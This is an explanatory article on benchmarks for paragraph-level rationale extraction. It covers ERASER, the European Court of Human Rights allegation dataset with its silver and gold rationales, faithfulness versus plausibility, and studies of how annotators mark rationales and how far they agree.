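# Paragraph-level rationale extraction: how the benchmarks are built and scored, and what the scores show

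## What the task asks of a text classifier

Document classification, or text categorization, is the task of sorting documents into a fixed set of categories. Sebastiani, in *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, defines it as a yes-or-no decision for every pair of a document and a category. A classifier is a program that makes these decisions. In the machine-learning approach, it learns from documents that people have already labelled. Junk mail filters work this way, as do systems that file newspaper articles under sport or politics.

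In single-label classification, each document gets exactly one category. The task is binary if the only choices are a category and its opposite. In multi-label classification, a document may get any number of categories, including none. Sebastiani's example is a news article about Bill Clinton attending the funeral of the jazz trumpeter Dizzy Gillespie. The article could go under politics, jazz, both or neither, and two experts may well disagree about which. Programmers often break a multi-label task into one binary decision per category, which is safe only if the categories are independent.

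In rationale extraction, a text classifier must return a label and the passages of the document that justify it, which are called the rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that brings together seven datasets of this kind, defines rationales as "snippets that support outputs". A person can also produce a rationale by highlighting passages in the document. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls explanations written in new words "abstractive". These are harder to evaluate than extracted rationales, which a program can compare by counting where the model's passages overlap with a person's.

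Take an invented case, laid out like a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which rules on complaints that states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The case carries the label "prohibition of torture", and its facts fill ten numbered paragraphs:

1. The applicant was born in 1979 and works as a welder in a port town.
2. On the evening of 4 March the police stopped his car and arrested him on suspicion of handling stolen goods.
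3. According to the applicant, two officers punched and kicked him in the police van.
4. At the station, officers left him handcuffed to a radiator until morning, without food or water.
5. The next day a judge released him on bail and set a date for trial.
6. He paid a fee and collected his car from the police pound.
7. On 6 March a hospital doctor examined him and recorded two broken ribs and bruising across his back.
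8. In June the district court convicted him of handling stolen goods. He appealed to a higher court, which upheld the conviction.
9. While he was serving his sentence, the prison clinic renewed his prescription for asthma, which he had had since childhood.
10. He left prison in November.

A lawyer looking for evidence of ill-treatment in a ten-paragraph document marks paragraphs 3, 4 and 7. A model predicts the right label and selects paragraphs 3, 7, 8 and 9. It also gives each selected paragraph a confidence score, and the order from highest to lowest is 3, 8, 7, 9. A mask represents each selection as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit per paragraph. The lawyer's mask is 0011001000 and the model's is 0010001110.

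Real classifiers make similar mistakes. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) trained models on cases from this court. The models easily mistook references to health problems and medical examinations for support for a torture complaint, and made a similar mistake with references to appeals in higher courts and complaints about the right to liberty. In one case, a Russian prisoner died of heart failure caused by tuberculosis, and the model correctly predicted a complaint about the right to life. But its rationale included a paragraph in which the prisoner told the authorities about his medical history and doctors prescribed the standard treatment, and left out the paragraph in which he complained that the medical staff were ignoring him.

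### From film reviews to court cases

People first collected rationales to train classifiers, not to check a classifier's reasons. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) observed that a label alone gives a learning program very little information. A film review contains hundreds of words, any of which might be why it counts as positive, and the program needs many examples to work out which. They proposed that annotators, the people who label the data, should also highlight the words and phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or to avoid it. One of the three researchers did this for 1,800 reviews, with between eight and nine highlights in a typical review.

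To use the highlights, they deleted one from a review and required the classifier to be less sure of the label for the shortened text than for the original, by a set margin. Doing this for every highlight pushed the classifier towards the words that had mattered to the annotator. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. They also trained ordinary classifiers on reviews with some of the text removed. Deleting the highlighted phrases lowered accuracy, but keeping only those phrases lowered it more. The unmarked text contained plenty of usable signal, so a classifier can reach the right label using evidence that no human rationale would reveal.

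*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) added a requirement that this scheme lacked, that the classifier produce its own rationale. In its model, an extractor picks words out of the text, and a predictor must produce the rating from those words alone. The two are trained together, without human rationales. Training penalizes wrong ratings, long selections and selections scattered in many pieces. A rationale in this sense has to be short but sufficient for the prediction.

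Lei and colleagues used human annotations only to test their model. They worked with about 1.5 million beer reviews, each with separate ratings for qualities such as appearance, smell and palate. In 994 of the reviews, people had marked which sentences dealt with which quality. When the model selected 14% of the words to justify its rating for appearance, 96.3% of those words came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 80.6% for a rival method that selected the words a neural network had learned to weight most heavily. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%.

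These numbers are impressive for a model that was not trained on the marks, but the test was lenient. The marks show only what a sentence is about, not why the reviewer gave four stars instead of two, so a neutral word from the right sentence earned as much credit as the word that expressed the praise. Lei and colleagues chose beer reviews partly because they leave little ambiguity about what counts as a rationale. Rationales are harder to identify in a court case, because almost every paragraph is about the same dispute and it is hard to tell which ones support the complaint.

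Chalkidis and colleagues applied the two-part design to court cases and changed the unit of selection from the word to the paragraph. Their model takes the facts of a case as input and predicts which of 40 articles of the Convention the applicant says the state breached, a task they call alleged violation prediction. It must also select the paragraphs that best support its answer. The task is multi-label, whereas earlier work had mostly dealt with binary decisions. However, the model returns a single selection for the whole case, so the selection doesn't show which paragraph supports which article. In a case against Montenegro, the model predicted complaints about both a fair trial and the protection of property, and selected a paragraph about entries in the land register. The researchers could only suppose that this paragraph supported the property prediction.

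### What the choice of unit changes

The argument for using paragraphs is based on how this court writes its judgments. It sets out the facts in chronological order as a numbered list, and each paragraph can be understood on its own. Chalkidis and colleagues contrast a paragraph stating that the applicant was born in 1984 and lives in Switzerland, which supports no complaint, with one in which an applicant contends that police officers beat him after his arrest. A reader can quickly tell whether either paragraph supports a complaint. The researchers also argue that legal reasoning proceeds at the level of paragraphs. The court refers back to the facts by paragraph number when it gives its reasons.

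Single words are much harder to read as reasons than paragraphs are. "Kicked", "radiator" and "ribs" might summarize the invented case fairly, but only for someone who has already read it. Lei and colleagues therefore had to penalize scattered selections so that the chosen words would form phrases. Paragraphs don't have this problem. Paragraphs 3 and 7 make sense side by side even though three others separate them in the text. When Chalkidis and colleagues tried a similar penalty, it didn't help their model, so they dropped it.

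The drawback is that a selected paragraph doesn't show which of its details led the model to select it. The model may have selected paragraph 7 because of the broken ribs, as a lawyer will assume. Or it may have responded to the words "hospital" and "doctor", and would have selected the paragraph even if the doctor had found nothing wrong. Its selection of paragraph 9, about asthma, makes it reasonable to suspect the second explanation, but selecting whole paragraphs can't establish which is right.

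Random guesses are also more likely to be right when the units are large. Someone who picks four of the ten paragraphs at random will hit at least one of the lawyer's three five times out of six. Someone who picks a handful of words at random from a long document is much less likely to hit one of a few marked phrases. A count of hits is therefore less informative for paragraphs than for words, unless it is reported with the count expected from random selection.

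Researchers have mostly chosen the unit by habit. Herrewijnen and colleagues list some forty datasets with human rationales for text classification, and the court dataset of 2021 is the only one whose unit is the paragraph. Most use snippets, meaning runs of consecutive words. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that few studies have examined which unit suits which purpose, and cite one in which people preferred snippets to single words. Legal datasets don't all use paragraphs either. In a dataset of Indian Supreme Court cases, also from 2021 and listed in a companion table hosted by Utrecht University, five legal experts marked sentences.

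Research on the European court still uses both short fragments and whole paragraphs. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) extract short fragments from the court's cases. For one of their two methods, they set a minimum of five tokens (words or pieces of words) because they considered a single token very unlikely to make a meaningful rationale. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) prompt GPT-5.4, a large language model from OpenAI, to write a legal assessment that cites numbered paragraphs, and compare those citations with the court's own.

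### Agreement, plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers usually judge a model's rationale by measuring its overlap with a human one, and most agreement scores build on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's selected paragraphs that the person also marked. Recall is the share of the person's marked paragraphs that the model also selected. Either is easy to inflate alone. A model that selects the entire document has perfect recall, and one that selects only the paragraph it ranks highest has a good chance of perfect precision. F1 combines the two into one number that is high only if both are high.

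It is less clear what we can learn about the model from such a score, because a rationale can be good in two separate ways. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Agreement with a lawyer's marks is evidence of plausibility, but at most indirect evidence of faithfulness. Paragraph 3 is about the most plausible reason in the invented case, but the model may have based its prediction mainly on the word "prison" in paragraph 9, if cases that mention prisons often had the torture label in its training data.

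The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the program reached it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with none at all. They also hold that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Even if the lawyer thinks paragraph 8 is a good reason for the label, finding out whether the model relied on it takes experiments on the model.

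Some rationales come from a model like that of Lei and colleagues, which selects text as part of making its prediction. Others come from an attribution method, which is applied to a trained classifier and scores each piece of the input by its influence on the prediction. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if a piece of the input changed very slightly. LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results to estimate each word's importance. The highest-scoring pieces become the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a map of such scores as a claim about which parts of the input mattered to the model, and such a claim can be false.

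Researchers disagree about whether selecting the text first avoids the problem. DeYoung and colleagues describe models that pass only the selected snippets to the classifier as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg, replying to this type of argument in general, say that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs the same tests as any other. Herrewijnen and colleagues are closer to Jacovi and Goldberg, saying that selecting text beforehand shows what input the predictor received, but not how it got from there to the label. That seems right for the invented case, because a predictor that receives only paragraphs 3, 7, 8 and 9 cannot have read paragraph 4, but it may have ignored three of the four it did receive.

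## The European Court of Human Rights dataset

### How a case runs

Someone who believes that a state has breached their rights can lodge an application with the European Court of Human Rights, alleging breaches of particular articles of the Convention. The Court forwards the application to the government, and the two sides exchange arguments about the facts and the law. The judges then rule on each alleged breach in turn. They very rarely find a breach of an article that the applicant did not raise.

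*Case of K.I. v. Russia* (2017) is an example of how the European Court of Human Rights lays out a judgment. K.I. was a Tajik national living in Russia, and the Tajik authorities had charged him with taking part in an extremist religious movement. The first six paragraphs cover the procedure, from his application to the Court in August 2014, through notice to the Russian government in January 2015, to the ruling in November 2017. Paragraphs 7 to 23 give the facts: his arrest in Moscow, the orders extending his detention, his appeals, the decision to expel him and his failed request for refugee status. The next five paragraphs summarize the relevant law and reports of torture in Tajikistan.

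The Court's own assessment starts at paragraph 29, with a separate heading for each alleged breach. The judgment ends with the ruling that expelling K.I. to Tajikistan would breach Article 3, the prohibition of torture. The Court also ruled that his detention while Russia considered extraditing him was lawful under Article 5, the right to liberty, but that the Russian courts had breached another part of that article by taking too long over his appeals against the detention.

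In the dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues released in 2021, the input for this case is paragraphs 7 to 23, and the label is Articles 3 and 5. The input excludes the assessment and the ruling.

### Why the label is the allegation

Earlier research on this court, including a 2019 study by some of the same researchers, tried to predict the rulings. Chalkidis and colleagues chose to predict allegations instead because the facts alone rarely determine a ruling, which also depends on legal argument and past judgments. In K.I.'s case, the Court relied on international reports about Tajikistan and on its own earlier decisions about sending people there. Neither appears in paragraphs 7 to 23, so no selection from those paragraphs could fully justify the ruling. It is much easier to tell from them what he complained about, because they describe his months in detention and how he told several authorities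 that he risked ill-treatment if he returned.

Another problem with the 2019 study was that the model had to predict which articles the state had violated, as if the judges considered the whole Convention in every case. Judges consider only the violations the applicant alleges, so the model had to predict the allegations first and then the outcome. Predicting allegations isolates the first step, a task lawyers also face when preparing an application. Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that such a model could help applicants identify which complaints their facts support and help judges find the relevant facts faster, but they mainly use the task to test rationale extraction.

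Predicting which articles an applicant will invoke is an easier and shallower task than predicting which ones the court will find violated. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares allegation prediction to topic classification. For example, a model reads about government surveillance and names the right to private life. A paragraph can reveal the topic of a complaint without showing that the complaint is justified. A rationale for an allegation therefore explains why someone might complain under an article, and readers should not treat it as a reason to think the state broke the law.

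For the most common articles, predicting rulings would have been closer to predicting allegations than it sounds. T.Y.S.S and colleagues report that in the 9,000 training cases, the Court found a violation in 85% of those alleging a breach of Article 6 (the right to a fair trial) and 87% of those about the protection of property, but 31% of those about discrimination. A model trained on rulings could therefore do well on fair-trial and property cases just by recognizing the complaint, and its rationales might look much like rationales for allegations.

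### Eleven thousand cases

The cases come from HUDOC, the Court's public database. According to the *Dataset Card for the ECtHR cases dataset* on Hugging Face, which distributes the data, the researchers extracted everything except the gold rationales from HUDOC's web pages and metadata files. The dataset has about 11,000 cases in English. The oldest 9,000 are for training, the next 1,000 for development (adjusting a model's settings), and the newest 1,000 for testing. The Court decided the test cases between 5 October 2017 and 7 July 2019.

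Splitting by date makes the test more realistic, because a model in use would also meet cases newer than any in its training data. It also makes the test harder, because the mix of complaints changes over time. Article 6 is among the labels in 60% of training cases but only 39% of test cases, while the share for Article 8, the right to respect for private life, rises from 12% to 19%.

Chalkidis and colleagues count 40 articles that a state can violate and exclude the rest as procedural, such as those on the number of judges and their election. The average case has 1.8 allegations in the training set and 1.7 in the other two sets. Most of the 40 articles are rare, with 28 appearing in fewer than 100 training cases each. Nine articles account for about 88% of the allegations in the test set, so the benchmark is mostly about fair trials, ill-treatment, detention, private life and property.

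Test cases have 25.2 fact paragraphs on average, ranging from 5 to 259. An average over cases weights every case equally, even though finding the relevant third of 5 paragraphs is a different task from finding the relevant third of 259.

### Silver rationales from the Court's references

Chalkidis and colleagues obtained rationales for all 11,000 cases without paying lawyers by using the Court's references to numbered paragraphs of the facts. They searched each judgment with regular expressions (text-matching patterns) for phrases such as "See paragraphs 2 and 4". The paragraphs of the facts with those numbers become the silver rationale, stored as a list of positions. The search has to skip references to paragraphs in other judgments, which the Court also cites often.

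The justification is that the judges referred to these facts when ruling on the allegations, so the facts probably matter. On average, the silver rationale contains 24% of a case's paragraphs in the training set, 30% in the development set and 31% in the test set. Individual cases can be far from these averages. For example, the sample record on Hugging Face, about a Slovak writer whose poem led to a court case, has fact paragraphs numbered 8 to 41 and a silver rationale of one paragraph.

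The method misses any fact that the judges use without citing its paragraph number. In K.I.'s case, the only earlier paragraph they cite by number is paragraph 25, which lists reports on the situation in Tajikistan and lies outside the facts. They discuss the facts at length, noting that K.I. raised the risk of ill-treatment in the extradition, expulsion and refugee proceedings and examining how many days each of his appeals took, but they don't cite the paragraphs that state those facts. By this method, the case should have no silver rationale, even though the facts were clearly relevant to the judges' assessment.

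### Gold rationales from one lawyer

The gold rationales cover 50 of the test cases. Dimitrios Tsarapatsanis, a lecturer at York Law School and one of the paper's co-authors, made all of them. Chalkidis and colleagues chose cases with 25 facts, give or take ten, and tried to represent the defendant states fairly. They also required allegations under Articles 2, 3, 5 or 6, which protect life, prohibit torture, and guarantee liberty and a fair trial. The facts matter more in how the Court applies these four articles than in how it applies, say, the right to freedom of expression.

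Tsarapatsanis first read all the facts of a case and decided which of the four articles the applicant should have invoked. He then marked the paragraphs that "clearly" indicated an allegation under the articles he had chosen. On average he marked 36% of the paragraphs, but the share varied a lot. In a Croatian case about repeated extensions of a drug suspect's detention, he marked 10 of 15.

Because he chose the articles himself, Chalkidis and colleagues could score him on the labels just as they would score a model. They used micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all the articles and computes a single F1 from them. The best model came fairly close to him, and beat him on Article 5:

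| Complaint about | Best model (F1) | Expert (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Life (Article 2) | 82.4 | 88.9 |
| Torture (Article 3) | 92.7 | 95.5 |
| Liberty (Article 5) | 88.0 | 85.7 |
| Fair trial (Article 6) | 84.2 | 95.0 |
| All four together (micro-F1) | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The expert's score of 92.3 confirms that a specialist can usually infer the allegations from the facts. He missed a few complaints under Articles 2 and 6, and in a few cases he expected complaints under Articles 3 and 5 that the labels did not include. He explained that applicants' lawyers tend to raise only what they can prove. For example, if a man says the police tortured him but has no documents to support the claim, his lawyer may advise him to leave it out. The label then depends on legal tactics, which the facts section doesn't reveal.

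Tsarapatsanis marked paragraphs for the articles he had selected, not for those in the dataset. Where the two differ, the gold rationale may include support for a complaint that isn't in the label, or lack support for one that is. A model that predicted every label correctly could therefore still lose points on its rationale. With a micro-F1 of 92.3 this can't happen often, but in a sample of 50 cases even a handful can affect the score.

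### Where silver and gold part ways

In the 50 cases with both kinds of rationale, the silver rationales contain 31% of the paragraphs and the gold ones 36%. They differ more in content than in size. Chalkidis and colleagues found that silver rationales omit some paragraphs that the expert marked and include others that he rejected as technical. An example is a statement that the national court did not accept the applicant's allegations. The judges may need it for their account of the case, but it does not support a complaint.

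K.I.'s case, discussed in Chalkidis and colleagues' appendix, is an extreme example. Their model failed to select paragraphs 9, 11, 13 and 20, which they list as clear signs of a complaint about the right to liberty. Paragraph 9 covers the arrest and the first detention order, paragraphs 11 and 13 cover extensions of the detention, and paragraph 20 shows that he was still in detention in 2015. A search for the Court's numbered references would find none of these four paragraphs.

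The four paragraphs are also a poor guide to what the judges decided about Article 5. The judges found that the authorities had handled the extradition diligently and that holding K.I. in the meantime was lawful. The breach was the time his appeals took, 49 days for one and 79 for the other. Those delays appear in paragraphs 12 and 14, which give the dates when he appealed and when the court dismissed his appeals, but neither paragraph is on the list. Paragraph 20 concerns a later period of detention, on which the judges made no finding under Article 5. The four listed paragraphs are sensible reasons to expect a complaint about liberty, but a lawyer asked to justify the ruling would probably have started with paragraphs 12 and 14.

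So a low score against silver rationales may mean that a model picked the wrong facts, or that it picked good ones that the judges didn't cite by number. But Chalkidis and colleagues report that their own models ranked in the same order against silver and gold rationales, and suggest that silver ones may be good enough to rank systems. That is plausible for similar models trained on the same task, but less safe for systems that select text in very different ways, because one of them might favour the technical paragraphs that judges tend to cite.

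### What fifty marked cases cannot support

One annotator's markings are not enough to distinguish a model's error from a difference of opinion between lawyers. If the model selects a paragraph that Tsarapatsanis left unmarked, another specialist might have marked it. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) asked two experts to mark cases from the same court, and the two agreed only weakly.

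A model can also give a good explanation without finding every marked paragraph. Chalkidis and colleagues describe the gold rationales as exhaustive, meaning they cover all the relevant facts, but report that the expert who reviewed the cases thought parts of a rationale could also justify an allegation. If five paragraphs each describe a separate extension of someone's detention, two of them may be enough to convince a reader. A model that selects only those two still loses recall for missing the other three.

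The choice of articles further limits the conclusions. Gold rationales exist only for complaints that are relatively easy to trace to particular events, such as a beating or an arrest. Complaints about the lack of an effective remedy (Article 13) or about discrimination (Article 14) arise in many different ways and often depend on legal technicalities. A good score on the 50 cases is not evidence that a model can find the facts behind these complaints.

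Each case also has a single list of gold paragraphs, however many articles it involves, so the marks don't show which article each paragraph supports. Suppose a model predicts only the torture complaint for K.I. and selects paragraphs 9, 11 and 13. All three would count as hits, even though they are about detention and have no bearing on its prediction. Xu and colleagues criticize the dataset for this, and they collected separate marks for every article alleged in a case. They also object that experts who disagree with a given label may produce biased explanations for it. This second objection doesn't seem to apply to the 2021 gold rationales, because Tsarapatsanis was free to choose the articles himself.

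### Faults in the source data

Some problems lie in the Court's records and affect all 11,000 cases, not only the 50 that a lawyer marked. Xu and colleagues took each case's list of allegations from HUDOC's metadata, and their experts noticed that some lists were incomplete. The researchers then compared the metadata with the judgments for all 50 of their sampled cases and found mismatches in about a quarter. Their experts believe that the database mainly registers the principal allegation and omits subsidiary ones.

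The label for K.I.'s case has this fault. He also complained under Article 13 that Russia had offered him no effective remedy, and the judgment has a heading for this complaint. The judges declared it admissible but saw no need to examine it separately because of what they had found under Article 3. The dataset's label lists only Articles 3 and 5, so a model that correctly predicted all three articles would have Article 13 marked wrong.

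It is uncertain how common such gaps are in the 2021 dataset. Xu and colleagues drew their cases from 2019 to 2022, mostly after the period that dataset covers, and their sample was not random because they chose cases so that each of ten articles appeared at least five times. But both datasets took information from the same database, and a rate near a quarter would matter when the average case has fewer than two allegations. Such gaps could be a second explanation for the expert's apparent mistakes. Where he expected a complaint about torture or liberty that the label lacked, the applicant's lawyer may have left it out, as he thought, or the database may have omitted a complaint that the applicant made.

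The labels also seem to err in the other direction. Article 35, a label in 107 test cases, sets the conditions for the Court to accept a complaint, so an applicant can hardly accuse a state of breaching it. The Slovak writer's case is labelled with Article 36, which governs how third parties may take part in proceedings. Hugging Face describes the labels as the "articles under discussion", which fits these entries better than "alleged violations".

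Another problem is that the facts section, which the models read, may not be neutral. T.Y.S.S and colleagues point out that court staff draft it during the proceedings and don't finalize it until after the decision. The staff may therefore know the outcome while they are still editing, and may describe the events in a way that fits it. Xu and colleagues, one of whom had worked at the Court as a case lawyer, warned their annotators that the facts were not objective, because the applicant and the government had argued over them and the Court's Registry had then trimmed them.

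This can make labels easier to predict than they would be in practice, though it doesn't make them wrong. For rulings, the text may hint at the result. T.Y.S.S and colleagues cite earlier work which found that forecasting a ruling from documents written beforehand is harder than classifying finished judgments. The hints may be stronger for allegations, because the staff know from the start what the applicant complained about and have good reason to include the relevant facts. The benchmark imitates the start of a case using a document written at the end, whereas a lawyer preparing an application has only the client's account, including its irrelevant details.

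Some case documents predate the judgment. The European Court of Human Rights' *Knežević v. Croatia* (2013) is a statement of facts in the Croatian detention case, dated three months after the application and about four years before the judgment. Court staff writing such a statement would still have known the complaint, but not the ruling.

Other faults affect only the labels that record rulings, which the dataset includes but Chalkidis and colleagues didn't use in their experiments. Namazov and colleagues found cases that the dataset wrongly lists as having no violation. Labelling whole articles also loses information when the judges reach opposite conclusions about two parts of the same article, as they did about Article 5 in K.I.'s case. A researcher training a model to predict rulings has to deal with both problems, but neither affects the allegation labels, which don't depend on how the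 judges decided.

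## How people mark rationales and how far they agree

Only one lawyer marked the 50 gold cases in the court dataset, so agreement between lawyers can't be measured on them. Studies with several annotators have found that people who agree on a document's label often pick different text to justify it. Their choices also depend on how the researchers word the request and how the software lets them highlight text.

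### Seven datasets in one format

DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER entirely from datasets in which people had already marked supporting text, and converted them to a common format of inputs, labels and rationales. The inputs range from pairs of short sentences to full medical articles.

| Dataset | Task | Unit marked | Average length (tokens) | Share of text marked (training data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
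| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | Sentences | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | Passage | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive or negative | Short spans | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Decide whether a source supports or refutes a claim | Sentences | 327 | 20.0% |
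| MultiRC | Decide whether a proposed answer to a question is true | Sentences | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | Words and short spans | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | Words | 16 | 27.3% |

To convert BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the paragraphs that matched its questions, because the original articles had not been kept, and dropped any question without a close match. They removed FEVER claims that had too little evidence to judge or had support in more than one document. MultiRC questions can have several correct answers, so they turned each proposed answer into a separate true-or-false item.

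The rules for marking rationales come from the original datasets and differ between them. In e-SNLI, annotators had to highlight words in both sentences if the sentences contradicted each other, but could highlight words only in the second if the pair was neutral. If a model selects a word from the first sentence of a neutral pair, that word therefore counts as an error, however much it contributed to the model's prediction.

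### Enough evidence or all of it

A rationale can justify a label without containing all the evidence for it. Herrewijnen and colleagues contrast two sets of instructions. A 2011 project on aviation incident reports asked annotators to mark enough text for convincing support, but not to "go out of their way to mark everything". A 2020 project on Yelp reviews asked for all the words that indicated the sentiment. Asking for all the evidence produces exhaustive rationales, but Herrewijnen and colleagues found that very few projects do so explicitly.

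Marks that are sufficient but not exhaustive cause a problem for scoring because they leave good evidence unmarked. Suppose the lawyer in the invented torture case had marked only paragraphs 3 and 7, which describe the beating and the broken ribs. A model that selects paragraphs 3, 4 and 7 would have a precision of 2/3, because paragraph 4, which describes the handcuffing, would count as a false positive (a paragraph the model was wrong to select). With exhaustive marks, the same selection would have a precision of 1.

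DeYoung and colleagues considered the marks in FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI more or less exhaustive already. For the other three datasets, they paid people to mark test documents again:

- Two fluent English speakers marked each of the 200 film reviews in the test set, at $8.50 an hour and about five minutes per review.
- Four medical professionals marked 125 documents from Evidence Inference. Each document took 31 minutes and cost $13 on average, and only one person marked it.
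- Three crowd workers marked each of 199 BoolQ documents for $1.50 apiece. The work took 21 minutes on average, much longer than the researchers had expected, so the pay came to little more than $4 an hour.

In the validation data, exhaustive marking raises the share of marked text from 1.4% to 4.5% for the medical articles and from 7.5% to 19.1% for the film reviews. If the original marks were a subset of the exhaustive ones, a model that selected exactly the exhaustive rationale would get a precision of about 0.3 on the medical articles and 0.4 on the reviews when scored against the original marks. These figures are rough because the exhaustive marks cover fewer documents.

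Only some of the extra text is additional evidence. For the medical articles, the number of marked statements per question rises from 1.3 to 5, while their length hardly changes, so the original annotators had evidently left out most of the supporting statements. For the reviews, the number of highlights rises by only about half, from 7.6 to 11.8 per review, but their average length almost doubles, from 6.6 to 12.8 tokens. Much of the extra text in the reviews may come from annotators highlighting whole clauses where the earlier ones had highlighted phrases.

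Researchers still use the exhaustive marks on film reviews. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) evaluates a model on them because the task is so simple that a mismatch with the human marks is unlikely to come from the model misunderstanding the text.

### Cohen's kappa

The share of paragraphs on which two annotators made the same choice is a misleading measure of agreement when most paragraphs are irrelevant. Suppose two lawyers each mark three paragraphs of a 100-paragraph case, with none in common. They still made the same choice on the other 94, nearly all of which neither lawyer would have considered marking.

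Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each annotator marked their actual number of paragraphs but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below it. The two lawyers who agreed on 94 of 100 paragraphs have a kappa of −0.03.

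In the invented torture case, the first lawyer marked paragraphs 3, 4 and 7. A second lawyer marks 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. She may think that the judge who saw the man on the morning after the alleged beating should have asked about his injuries, and that the courts that later tried him had further chances to do so. Kappa takes three steps:

1. Both lawyers marked 3, 4 and 7, and neither marked 1, 2, 6, 9 or 10. They made the same choice on eight of ten paragraphs, so observed agreement is 0.80.
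2. The first lawyer marked 30% of the paragraphs and the second 50%. By chance, both would mark a given paragraph with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and neither would with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50.
3. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

By a common convention, values between 0.4 and 0.6 count as moderate agreement and values between 0.6 and 0.8 as substantial. DeYoung and colleagues report substantial or better agreement for every dataset where they measured it. But the evidence is thinner than that sounds:

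| Dataset | Mean kappa | Documents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.85 | 24 | Research team's marks with the existing ones |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 9,807 | Each of three annotators with their majority |
| MultiRC | 0.73 | 99 | Research team's marks with the existing ones |
| Movie Reviews | 0.71 | 96 | Each of two annotators with their majority |
| CoS-E | 0.62 | 100 | Research team's marks with the existing ones |
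| BoolQ | 0.62 | 199 | Each of three annotators with their majority |
| Evidence Inference | none | none | One annotator per document |

The highest agreement figure comes from only 24 documents. DeYoung and colleagues did not measure agreement on the medical articles, but they expected it to be high because the annotators were medical professionals.

Comparing annotators with a majority also gives higher agreement scores than comparing them with each other, because each annotator helped form the majority. The effect is largest with only two annotators. For the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report that individual annotators had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.69 against the majority, which suggests that a word counted as the majority's choice only if both people had marked it. Under that rule, the majority rationale in the torture case would be paragraphs 3, 4 and 7. The first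 lawyer would match it perfectly and the second would have a kappa of 0.60. Their average would be 0.80, although their kappa with each other is only 0.60.

### What changes the marks

Two experiments in 2022 tested how much the way rationales are collected affects the results. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) asked 332 people to label the same ten film reviews and highlight the words that supported their labels. They randomly varied the instructions and the interface, with at least 18 people in each condition.

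The participants almost always agreed on the labels, but they agreed less on what to highlight. Krippendorff's alpha for the highlights was only about 0.3 in the standard conditions. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it works with any number of annotators. Everybody tended to mark a few obvious words, such as "worst" in "worst movie I have seen". They differed over indirect remarks, such as one reviewer's comment that the film was worth watching only if every other film on earth had been destroyed.

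The wording of the instructions made little difference to how much people marked. Across six wordings, the typical participant marked between 9% and 13% of the words, and the differences between wordings were not statistically significant. People who read the same instructions differed much more from one another. A quarter of them marked less than 9% of the words, and another quarter marked more than 18%.

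The interface mattered more. When participants could drag the cursor over several words at once, the median participant marked 14% of the text. When they had to click on each word separately, the median was 6%. Half of those who could drag marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen", but only three of the 18 who had to click did. In one of the groups that had to click, Sullivan and colleagues asked participants to select "words" instead of "words and phrases". That group mostly marked single adjectives without their context and agreed somewhat better, with an alpha of 0.38 instead of 0.29.

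Large groups gave much more stable results than small ones. The researchers counted how often people chose each word under one set of instructions and correlated those counts with the counts under another set. The correlations were about 0.6 with three randomly chosen people per set and above 0.9 with 18. Many rationale datasets have three or fewer annotators per document, so another group of the same size could easily have produced noticeably different marks.

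In some conditions, participants also marked evidence for the label they had rejected, typically about 4% of the words. Most of them marked at least one word as evidence for both labels, such as "interesting" in "not very interesting". A dataset that collects evidence only for the chosen label, as is usual, misses this information. However, marking evidence for both labels took 3.8 times as long as labelling alone, while marking it only for the chosen label took 2.5 times as long.

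Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, ran a similar experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They used 100 common-sense questions from CoS-E and 100 sentences from film reviews. When they admitted any worker with an approval rate above 80% on earlier tasks, 17% of the CoS-E submissions had no words marked, although the researchers had told workers they would reject such submissions. A cut-off of 95% reduced this to 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first word of each text or marked words apparently at random. For the rest of the study, the researchers picked reliable workers by hand after a trial task.

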